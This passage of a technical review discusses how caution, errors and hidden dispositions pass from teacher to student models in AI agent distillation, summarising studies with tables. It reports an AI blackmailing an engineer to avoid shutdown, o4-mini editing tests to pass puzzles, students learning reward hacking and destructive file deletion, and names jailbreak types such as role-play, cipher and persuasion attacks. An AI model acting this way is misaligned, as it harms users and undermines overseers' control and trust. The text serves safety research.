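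The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones. All 30 involved creating or updating one of five kinds of record in the same software. If caution copied from a teacher weakens when an agent moves from one form to another in the same program, it may well weaken more when the agent moves from a form to a command line.

### Why the safe action may change more sharply

Slutzky and colleagues argue that the gap arises because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the ordinary way does, although a simpler explanation could be that the students needed more examples. "Free some space on the test server" and "free some space on the accounts server" differ by one word, and the same deletion command would achieve both. But the safe course may be to run the command on the first server and look for another copy on the second.

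They prove a version of this claim for a much simpler kind of agent, a controller that steers a system toward zero. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers that changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's action, $w_t$ is a disturbance, and $A$, $B$ and $D$ are fixed matrices. At each step the controller pays a cost of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$. The matrix $Q$ is the task, since it sets how much each departure from zero costs, and $R$ is the fixed cost of acting. The best controller multiplies the state by a matrix $K(Q)$. The unsafe controller, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, minimises the expected cost under random disturbances that average to zero. The safe one, $K_{\text{safe}}$, minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of limited total size.

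A student that learns from some tasks has to guess $K(Q)$ for the others. This is harder if a small change in the task can require a large change in the controller. The Lipschitz constant measures the largest such change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|_F}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how sharply the safe controller changes, relative to the unsafe one:

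$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|_2\,\big(2 + 4\,\|B\|_2^2\,\|R^{-1}\|_2\big)} \cdot \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The norm $\|A\|_2$ is the most that $A$ can stretch any state, so it indicates how much of a deviation remains at the next step. $\|B\|_2$ indicates how strongly actions move the system, and $\|R^{-1}\|_2$ is large when some actions are lightly penalized. The alignment factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when deviations last longest in the direction where actions are strongest and least penalized.

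With $\alpha$, $\|B\|_2$ and $\|R^{-1}\|_2$ all equal to 1, the coefficient is $1/(6\|A\|_2)$. The theorem assumes that the system settles quickly, which for these values means that $\|A\|_2$ is below about 0.26. If $\|A\|_2$ is 0.05, the coefficient is 3.3, so the safe controller's constant is at least 3.3 times the unsafe one's. If $\|A\|_2$ is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.83, so the bound still holds but doesn't prove that the safe controller changes more sharply than the unsafe one.

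A system with only one number as its state shows what the constant can hide. Let $A$ be 0.05 and let $B$, $R$ and $D$ be 1, so that the task is a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and the controller sets $u = -kx$. For the unsafe controller, $k$ rises gently from 0 to about 0.025 as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. The safe controller minimises the worst-case cost, which is proportional to

$$\frac{q + k^2}{(1 - |0.05 - k|)^2}$$

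The solution is $k = q/0.95$ until $q$ reaches 0.0475, and $k = 0.05$ from there on. At its steepest, the safe controller changes about 21 times as fast as the unsafe one. This happens only in the first 5 percent of the range, and the safe controller is constant over the rest. A student would find most of those tasks easy. The Lipschitz constant measures only the steepest change, so a high value doesn't mean that a typical new task is hard.

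The simulations are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. In randomly generated systems with four and eight dimensions, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, including in systems that violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the controller for new tasks in ten dimensions. The squared error, relative to the size of the correct controller, was 12.7 percent for the safe controller and 0.14 percent for the unsafe one. They also trained networks to fly a simulated quadcopter to new locations. The relative squared error in the network's actions was 0.25 percent with an unsafe teacher, 1.4 percent with a teacher that avoided forbidden zones, and 1.9 percent with one that had trained against gusts of wind.

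It is uncertain how much of this applies to language agents. The theorem covers coping with disturbances but not avoiding forbidden states. It also assumes that the controller observes the whole state, whereas an agent cleaning a disk may not know whether a copy exists. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two tasks described in words, so the theorem's constant has no clear counterpart for language agents. A language model also starts with knowledge from pretraining, including many accounts of failed backups, whereas a network that learns a controller starts with none. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation, and other kinds of training may behave differently. The theory offers a plausible explanation of the CRM result, but the evidence that learned caution carries over in language agents comes from the result itself.

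### Teaching reasons instead of responses

The CRM students learned a careful teacher's actions but not the reasons for them. Several experiments suggest that models apply their training more widely when the training text includes reasons, although none involved training a small agent on risk analyses.

In a chat safety study, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones, with GPT-4o as the teacher. In one version, the target for a harmful request was a direct refusal. In the other, GPT-4o received guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on its reasoning, score the safety of each part, and base its final answer on the lowest score. One filtering model discarded responses that didn't follow the guidelines, and another discarded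 those that didn't refuse. The student then trained on the remaining responses without seeing the guidelines.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter students. The last four rows are types of jailbreak that were not in the training data.

| Attack | Trained on refusals | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak Chat (mostly role-play) | 45.5% | 4.0% |
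| Self Cipher (a pretended secret code) | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests put in the past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92.0% | 44.0% |

The student trained on refusals and the one trained on reasoning both handled plain requests well, so testing only those would have shown little difference between them. When the training data grew from 800 to 5,000 harmful requests and from 2,500 to 30,000 ordinary ones, the refusal-trained student became more vulnerable to Jailbreak Chat and persuasion attacks, while the reasoning-trained student became more resistant to both.

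Wang and colleagues think the refusal-trained student already knew enough to resist the attacks but failed to use that knowledge. When they sampled 64 answers to each attack and counted only the safest one, Jailbreak Chat succeeded 5 percent of the time. But a model that randomly refuses in one answer out of 20 has a 96 percent chance of refusing at least once in 64, so chance alone could produce much the same result.

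In a smaller experiment, a student trained only to reason in steps did little better than the refusal-trained student, giving in to Jailbreak Chat prompts 30.0 percent of the time compared with 31.5 percent. In one example, it reasoned that a request to plan a violent protest was harmful, then supplied a plan anyway. Adding reflection and scores lowered the rate to 11.0 percent, and requiring the answer to follow from the lowest score lowered it to 4.5 percent. This suggests that training text for risk analysis should state how the findings lead to the decision, as in "no one has confirmed a second copy, so the deletion must wait", rather than only list concerns before a decision such as "update".

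The case for reasoning has two other limits. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a model that already had safety training, persuasive arguments still succeeded 26 percent of the time. Two existing methods that alter a model's internal representations, with no reasoning in the training text, brought this down to 2 and 4 percent. The researchers measured usefulness on coding, mathematics and tool use, but not on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the student refusing more requests in general, which would make it less useful as an agent.

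#### Advice as training for action

The other main experiment, in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), tested models acting as agents. It used fictional situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

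They then added an instruction to the prompt that encouraged the model to think about honesty, established rules and its own uncertainty, generated new responses, and removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. Both sets of responses avoided the unethical act, and results were similar when the sets were the same size.

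But the first set also contained reasoning. In a published example from it, the model describes its situation and goals at length before declining to sabotage a rival system. Responses in the second set more often discussed why the act would be wrong. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of explanation, and it suggests that for caution to carry over, an explanation must include the considerations that should decide the next case. An analysis of the backup deletion could describe the disk, the folder and the command in detail and still teach little that applies to an email.

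Training on cases that resemble the test improved the model's score on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because a developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

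The best training set was the one least similar to the test. It consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, but the model has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each draft response after rereading the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent, barely below its starting value.

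Developers of small agents could try something similar by adding chats in which an administrator asks whether to delete some old backups and the teacher explains what to find out first. Such chats need no simulated computer and could easily cover many kinds of work. But the honeypot tests measure whether a model resists doing something it can recognise as wrong, whereas the agent in the backup example makes an honest mistake by not looking for another copy. Advice might teach a student to look, but not how to find the answer in forty earlier observations. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far more capable than a typical student, and it learned from text written by Claude models, so the experiment doesn't show what a small model would gain from a stronger teacher.

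#### How general the improvement is

Other work from Anthropic and its research fellows gives mixed evidence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents, so examples alone evidently don't determine which principle a model learns. The CRM student had the same problem, since a warning about a nine-digit number fits many rules.

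In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. Training against a failure can therefore carry over to new settings, at least when the failure is well defined and has public tests.

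Anthropic's broader experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment from a team that studies the models' internals, not a controlled comparison, and it concerns frontier models. Lindsey wrote it seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the methods that worked on blackmail have apparently not solved the general problem.

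### Whether written analyses would narrow the gap

A written analysis could help because it breaks one complicated step into two simpler ones. The CRM student had to go straight from a form to the right action, which names a particular field and value. A student that first writes "this phone number has nine digits and a valid one has ten, so warn the user" can use the same sentence for an account, a contact or a sales lead. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. They don't discuss written analyses, but a good analysis would be one such representation.

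Writing a risk analysis before acting helps on a new task only if the student can do the checks it reports. A model with 1 billion parameters may miscount the digits in a phone number, or write that there are ten because most of its training examples had ten. The analysis also has to cover the risks specific to the new task. Learning to check phone numbers and dates does not teach a student to check for a second copy when it first encounters a folder of backups.

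Supplying the rule at run time may therefore matter as much as the analysis. Wang and colleagues tested this against PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another complies. PAIR succeeded against their 70-billion-parameter student 58 percent of the time after training on reasoning, and 94 percent after training on refusals. When the researchers added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt, the rates fell to 4 and 84 percent, so the guideline helped the student trained on reasoning far more. They wrote it after seeing which attacks worked, so the rate would probably be higher than 4 percent for an attack nobody has studied. Still, this matches the earlier result from chat moderation, where training on reasoning helped most when the policy was new.

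SafePred already gives its student the written policies with every action. The CRM students had neither the rules nor any analyses, so their results can't show which of the two would have helped more. The same data could answer this with four students of the safe teacher: one with actions only, one with the rules added, one with analyses added, and one with both. Four students of the unsafe teacher would provide the comparison, with ordinary plans of similar length in place of the risk analyses. Without them, a gain might come from having more text to learn from. The extra loss from copying a safe teacher is

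$$G = (E^{\text{new}}_{\text{safe}} - E^{\text{familiar}}_{\text{safe}}) - (E^{\text{new}}_{\text{unsafe}} - E^{\text{familiar}}_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $E$ is the error rate. In the published results, $G$ is 9.5 − 1.2, or 8.3 points. If analyses lowered $G$ without raising the errors on familiar tasks, they would have helped caution carry over. Exact matching would be a poor measure here because it penalises new wording, so the researchers would do better to count missing warnings and unnecessary ones separately.

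Frontier teachers may also become less useful for teaching caution that carries over to new tasks. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a teacher does more of its reasoning before it writes anything, its text may contain fewer intermediate checks that a student could reuse. Prompting the teacher to give evidence for each claim would then become more important.

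Until someone runs such a comparison on agents, developers can at least measure the problem by holding out whole tasks. A random split of trajectories puts runs of the same task in both training and test data, which corresponds to the "familiar" column of the CRM results, where the two students looked almost the same. A fairer test of the disk-cleaning student would leave every deletion task out of the training data, teach caution through email and payment tasks, and then check whether the student asks about a second copy before it deletes the folder.

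## How teacher errors and dispositions reach the student

A student that applies its training to new tasks can also repeat its teacher's faults on them. The teacher may write something false about what an action will cause, and the student may learn to repeat it. The teacher may never mention a certain risk, so the student is not trained to check for it. A teacher may also have a disposition, such as a readiness to accept harm, that shifts the student's decisions even when the training text is unrelated to harm. A careful reader of the training data can catch many false statements, but will find missing risks much harder to notice and may see no sign of a disposition.

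### False statements that the student copies

Suppose an agent proposes to delete `backups_old` with a command that removes files permanently, and the teacher writes:

> The command moves the folder to the trash, where the user can still recover it. But the user did not mention backups. Update.

Because the decision is correct, a decision-match filter keeps the analysis, and the student wrongly learns that the command is reversible. If a user later asks it to delete such a folder by name, its other reason for caution no longer applies, so it will probably write "proceed" without warning that the loss is permanent.

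These errors differ from those in the medical experiments described earlier, where the student made many false statements of its own although the teacher's text was mostly accurate. To find out how readily students copy a teacher's mistakes, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models. Their students learned from both the correct answer and the teacher's probabilities:

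$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, P_S) + \alpha\,D(P_T \,\|\, P_S)$$

Here $H(y, P_S)$ is the student's loss on the correct answer $y$, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student relies on the teacher. The researchers used values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

A student may agree with its teacher only because both learned from the same data, so the researchers used two controls. One was a model trained on the correct answers alone, from the same starting parameters as the teacher but with the examples in a different order. The other went through the full distillation procedure with a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. The researchers measured how often each model agreed with the real teacher, separately for inputs the teacher got right and those it got wrong, and compared the distilled student with the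 better control.

When distillation made students clearly more like their teachers, it increased agreement mainly on the teacher's mistakes. The effect was strongest in a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. Agreement on the teacher's errors rose by up to 10 points, and agreement on its correct predictions by just over 2. The imbalance grew with $\alpha$. It also appeared when the student was half as wide as the teacher, although narrower students copied the teacher less overall.

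Part of this imbalance is unavoidable. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the teacher and the control trained on correct answers were each right about 95 percent of the time. They must therefore agree on at least about 95 percent of the inputs the teacher gets right, so distillation can raise that agreement by at most about five points. Agreement on the teacher's errors has much more room to rise. In the language test, a prediction also counts as an error whenever it differs from the character Shakespeare wrote, even if it would have made a valid word. The distilled language models were slightly more accurate than the controls. The study therefore shows that a student can improve and still pick up its teacher's particular mistakes, not that distillation makes students worse overall.

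None of these models wrote explanations or used tools, but there is reason to expect students to copy errors in risk analyses too, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text includes no second, correct text to pull the student away from the teacher's errors. This is like setting $\alpha$ to 1. A reference label can correct the student's decision, but it can't correct a false statement in the analysis, such as one about the trash folder.

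A student may also copy the kind of error without the exact words. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested on-policy distillation with a teacher that replaced an item's ID with a made-up one in 18.5 percent of samples. With the divergence in the same order as in the formula above, the student learned to depart from the real ID but did not learn the teacher's made-up string. This happened because an on-policy student practises the rest of a false ID only after starting to write one itself. A developer who searches a student's analyses for the teacher's known false sentences could therefore miss new ones of the same kind.

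### Risks that the teacher never considers

A harder case has no false sentence at all. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete `backups_old`, and a storage log shows that an off-site copy passed its restore test. The teacher writes:

> The user asked for this folder by name, and the off-site copy passed its restore test. Proceed.

Both statements are true. But the company encrypts its off-site copies, and the only copy of the key is in `backups_old`. The restore test passed because the key was still there. A judge that checks each claim against the trajectory finds nothing wrong, and a label based on authorisation and the restore test would also be "proceed".

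Training on this analysis can make the student less likely to mention the key. In the analysis, the decision begins right after the sentence about the restore test. Training raises the probability of the decision's first token at that point, which lowers the probability of everything else the student could have written there, including a question about encryption. A student that wrote such a question one time in ten before training may write it less often afterward. This follows from the loss, but nobody seems to have measured it for risk analyses.

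Frontier models can leave out important risks. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 car industry cases of unintended acceleration. The models had to describe the hazard and rate the risk, as safety engineers do. They scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on naming the people at risk when they first saw a few examples, but none scored above 0.20 on linking the hazard to the details of the situation. Wu and colleagues found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but left out context that was critical to safety.

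Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made some of this worse. Where engineers had called for special safety measures, the models wrongly judged ordinary quality control sufficient in 14.9 percent of cases without written reasoning and 41.0 percent with it. A long analysis from a teacher therefore doesn't guarantee that it has considered the right things.

Readers are also likely to miss an omission. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that in answers to people seeking mental health support, omissions, at 13.2 percent, were more common than false statements. An answer could be coherent and kind but lack a safety check or any advice on what to do in an emergency.

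#### When several teachers help

Having several teachers analyse each state can catch dangers that one teacher would overlook, but it helps less when the teachers overlook the same ones. Suppose each of three teachers misses the main danger in 200 of 1,000 states. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it in only about 8 states. If 150 of the 200 are the same for every teacher, all three will miss it in at least 150, and adding a fourth teacher that also misses those 150 won't lower that minimum.

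Models' mistakes appear to overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the teachers a developer would most like to combine may be among the most alike in their errors. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

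*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option, so the overlap may differ when a model has to think of a risk unprompted. Still, the result on voting suggests collecting every risk that any teacher names and checking each one against the trajectory, rather than taking a majority vote, which would discard a warning about the encryption key if only one of three teachers mentioned it. This would produce more false alarms. For risks that no model thinks of, the developer needs another source, such as reports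 of past data losses or an administrator who has had to restore an encrypted backup.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea that harmless-looking text can carry a disposition, and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A developer instructs a teacher to love cats and then asks it to continue lists of numbers. Software removes any output that contains anything but numbers, and a student trains on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

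A possible explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher prefers. When a student that started with the same parameters learns to match those numbers, the easiest adjustment may also make it resemble the teacher in other ways. This would explain why the early experiments worked mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters, and with LoRA it was weak when the added matrices were very small or very large. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

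These limits may offer a checker little protection. SafePred-8B's developers trained it with LoRA, and a checker normally runs with the same system prompt it was trained with. But a love of wolves is a simple trait, and a tendency to accept harm may transfer differently.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) used a teacher whose system prompt instructed it to be evil, and trained students on its answers to an unrelated task. As the training data grew, the share of the students' answers that were unsafe rose from 2.0 to 33.7 percent. But the students remained just as likely to begin with a refusal when they received a plainly harmful request, so a standard refusal test would have missed the change.

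The student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), each teacher preferred one of 30 colours, and its student often shifted toward similar colours, sometimes more strongly than toward the teacher's preferred colour. A developer who suspects that a teacher is careless with files should therefore also test how the student handles accounts and payments.

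### Science answers from harm-accepting teachers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a disposition can pass through the kind of text developers use for distillation. They made two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to put people at risk to reach a goal and one less willing. Both versions and the unaltered model answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers. The text contained no harmful requests or refusals, and the students came from other model families or an older Qwen generation.

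They then tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm after training on the teacher's text and after on-policy distillation.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's text | Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's text | Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy |
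|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Unaltered | 45.6% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 51.5% | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The two altered teachers were 31 points apart on the same test. Training on the teachers' science answers alone reproduced most of that difference, leaving their students 28 and 23 points apart. The gaps were smaller with on-policy training, at 7 and 9 points, but part of the difference still reached the students even though the teachers wrote none of the training text.

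When the teachers were altered versions of a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and the Granite students hardly differed from one another. On two tests of plainly harmful requests, the teacher's disposition made no consistent difference. The harm-avoiding teachers also made their students more cautious when only property was at stake, so the students did not simply become better at judging harm.

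Some of the signal was in a small number of words. At about 2 percent of positions, the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the loss, the gap between the Qwen students fell from 28 to 20 points, and the gap between the Granite students fell from 23 to 10. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. A reader could not have picked out the important words, because the same word mattered in some sentences and not in others.

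The difference also remained when another model rewrote the answers. Later training on pairs of better and worse responses made all the students avoid harm more often, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still trailed the unaltered teacher's by 7 to 15 points. Supervised fine-tuning on a safety dataset backfired, and every student then avoided harm in less than 8 percent of cases.

In another test, the safe way of doing a task kept failing, and the student could switch to a harmful tool. When the tool's name made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher used it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The results were less clear when the tool's name sounded harmless.

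### A destructive habit that passed through a filter

The closest evidence to the backup example comes from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* by Dang, Xie and Younis (2026). They trained a teacher agent to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file or closing an account, and had it write plans for tasks that did not call for such actions. They filtered out every plan that mentioned anything destructive and trained a student on the rest. They then tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose either a destructive action or a reversible one.

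Fine-tuning on short plans could make a student act hastily, whatever the teacher's habits. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones. They tested students in two settings. In one, the student wrote a single plan that was never carried out. In the other, software executed the student's tool calls, and it could investigate before acting. The table shows the main results for a teacher and student that were both copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

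| Model | Destructive first action, single plan | Destructive first action, executed | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the control teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-plan setting, the destructive teacher's student was 34.3 points above the untrained model, but some of that gap comes from fine-tuning in general. The gap over the control student was 28.6 points. In the executed setting it was 20.0 points, which is the better estimate for a real agent because an agent can usually look at a file before deleting it.

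The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 35.5 percent is the average of three training runs, which produced 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. The lowest is barely above the control student's average. With a Qwen model as the student, the average rose from 16.2 percent before training to 25.5 percent after, but one of the three runs ended well below the untrained model. A test of a related habit in a realistic command-line environment found the unwanted behaviour in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be chance.

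Explicit prohibitions mostly still worked. When the task forbade destruction, for example because an account was under a legal hold, students took a destructive action in 0 to 3 percent of cases in nearly every condition, although one reached 14.1 percent. Tasks like the backup example are more dangerous because "free some space" neither forbids nor requires deleting the folder, so the outcome depends on the agent's own tendencies.

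Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Dang and colleagues had a second model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction, and it found one example in 1,200. Removing that example did not reduce the average effect. The actions in the remaining plans were slightly more cautious than those in the control teacher's plans.

The filter may have added to the problem. It discarded between 39 and 84 percent of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control teacher's, so the student could have learned from which tasks were left. The filtering can't be the whole explanation, since the habit also passed to students of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter removed much less. The researchers could not determine what transmitted the habit.

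### A safe teacher with less safe students

A well-behaved teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three students safer by training them on the responses of OpenAI's unmodified o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, only some of which were in the training prompts. All three students gave unsafe answers more often than before.

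| Model | Before training | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher's own rate was 3.1 percent. The increase for Llama was small enough to be chance, but the other two appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA gave a similar result, 19.8 percent.

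About a third of the teacher's responses went beyond plain refusal, discussing a sensitive subject carefully or handling a role-play without revealing anything harmful. Removing these nuanced responses from the training data made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training (last column of the table). Gemma also improved, but remained less safe than before training. The likely reason is that o1-mini could judge how far it could safely go, while the students learned to engage with such requests without learning that judgment. This resembles the earlier chat-safety result, where a teacher that wavered over a role-play produced vulnerable students.

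The researchers also suggest that distillation amplified o1-mini's weaknesses. Their results don't establish this, because they did not report whether the students failed on the same prompts as the teacher. The study is therefore weak evidence that faults pass from teacher to student, but better evidence that training a weaker model on a strong model's safe text can make the weaker model less safe.

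Deleting the nuanced examples would be a bad solution for risk analyses because every "update" is a nuanced response. A student trained without them could only approve or refuse.

### Whether ordinary teachers pass on their faults

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its bad disposition on purpose, so that they would know which trait to look for and could compare the teacher with a control. The results are still relevant to normal distillation because ordinary teachers have dispositions too, but the effects are likely to be smaller with such teachers. Dang and colleagues' altered teacher, for instance, was meant to choose deletion in at least 80 percent of the cases where deletion was relevant.

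Some evidence also comes from unaltered teachers. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), o4-mini wrote solutions to number puzzles in an environment where it could also edit the test that checked them. When it couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 training examples were cheats.

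The students hardly cheated after supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, and several students learned to cheat, including some that had not cheated after the same reinforcement learning without the teacher's examples. One 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating in 96 percent of cases, while a Llama model of similar size never learned to cheat. When the researchers checked whether each puzzle was really solved and removed the examples that cheated before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero.

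Here the bad examples were visible, and a better filter would have removed them. In a risk analysis, the equivalent might be a teacher that writes "the user has confirmed that the backups are redundant" because this sentence gets its action approved. A filter that checks only whether the action was approved would keep that analysis.

Ordinary habits also pass from teacher to student. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding agent trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had adopted the teacher's whole range of actions. This is expected from imitation, and the habits were visible in the training data. So if a teacher tends to delete files without listing them first, its students may too.

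A result from *Imprinting* is closer to the hidden kind. Tang and Yen had unaltered small models rewrite the unaltered teacher's science answers, then trained the Qwen student on them. Nobody had given any of these models a disposition toward harm. The student avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training when one model did the rewriting, and 18.6 points more often when another did. Its decisions about harm thus changed a lot after training on text about science, though the cause is uncertain because the rewriters' answers may also have differed in quality or length. A developer who has a second model simplify the teacher's analyses should treat that model as another teacher.

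None of these studies shows an unaltered frontier teacher passing a destructive habit to an agent through risk analyses. A teacher's willingness to take risks would probably be easier to spot in risk analyses than in science answers, because it would affect how often the teacher writes "proceed" in doubtful cases. The student would also learn directly from those decisions.

### Testing the teacher and the student

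Reading the training data is still worthwhile, since it is the best way to find false statements and visible cheating. For the rest, the developer has to test how the models behave, starting with the teacher before it writes anything. The most useful tasks are ambiguous ones, because dispositions showed most clearly there and hardly at all in tests of harmful requests. For the disk-cleaning agent, the developer could use three versions of each task:

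- the user forbids deleting the folder
- the user only asks for free space
- the user asks for the folder to go, and a tested copy exists

A student that does well on the first and third can still be reckless on the second.

The same tests should compare the student with its base model and with a second student trained on the same states but with another teacher's analyses. If both students are more destructive than the base model, the cause may be the format or the fine-tuning. If only one is, its teacher is the more likely cause. In Dang and colleagues' results, three runs with the same teacher ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, so one training run per teacher is not enough for this comparison.

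The student that the developer releases needs its own test, whatever the average over several runs. If it takes no destructive action in 300 independent ambiguous tasks, its true rate of destructive actions on such tasks is probably below 1 percent. With only 30 tasks, the same result would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10 percent. The test should use the system prompt the student will have in practice, because a trait may appear under one prompt and not another.

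Detecting omissions requires tasks with a danger the developer already knows about, such as the encryption key in the backup folder. People who have dealt with real data losses are a better source of these dangers than the teacher, which can't be expected to suggest risks it overlooks. The developer can then count how often the teacher and the student mention each danger.

A developer who later adds reinforcement learning, as StepGuard's developers did, should then rerun all the tests, because the students in *Countdown-Code* would have passed a test for cheating before reinforcement learning.

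## How hedging, refusal and confidence are passed on

A student can learn a teacher's caution as hedged wording, a habit of refusing, or calibrated confidence. Hedging weakens a claim with words such as "may" or "possibly". Over-refusal means refusing too often, so it appears in the student's decisions rather than its wording. A calibrated student's confidence matches its accuracy, so if it assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 100 decisions, about 80 of them are right.

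A student model can learn hedging, refusal or confidence from its teacher without learning the other two. It might write "this may be irreversible" before every command and still approve them all, or refuse a third of harmless tasks without hedging. A well-calibrated student would have to express less confidence than its teacher wherever it knows less, so it couldn't just copy the teacher's wording.

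### Hedges without the knowledge behind them

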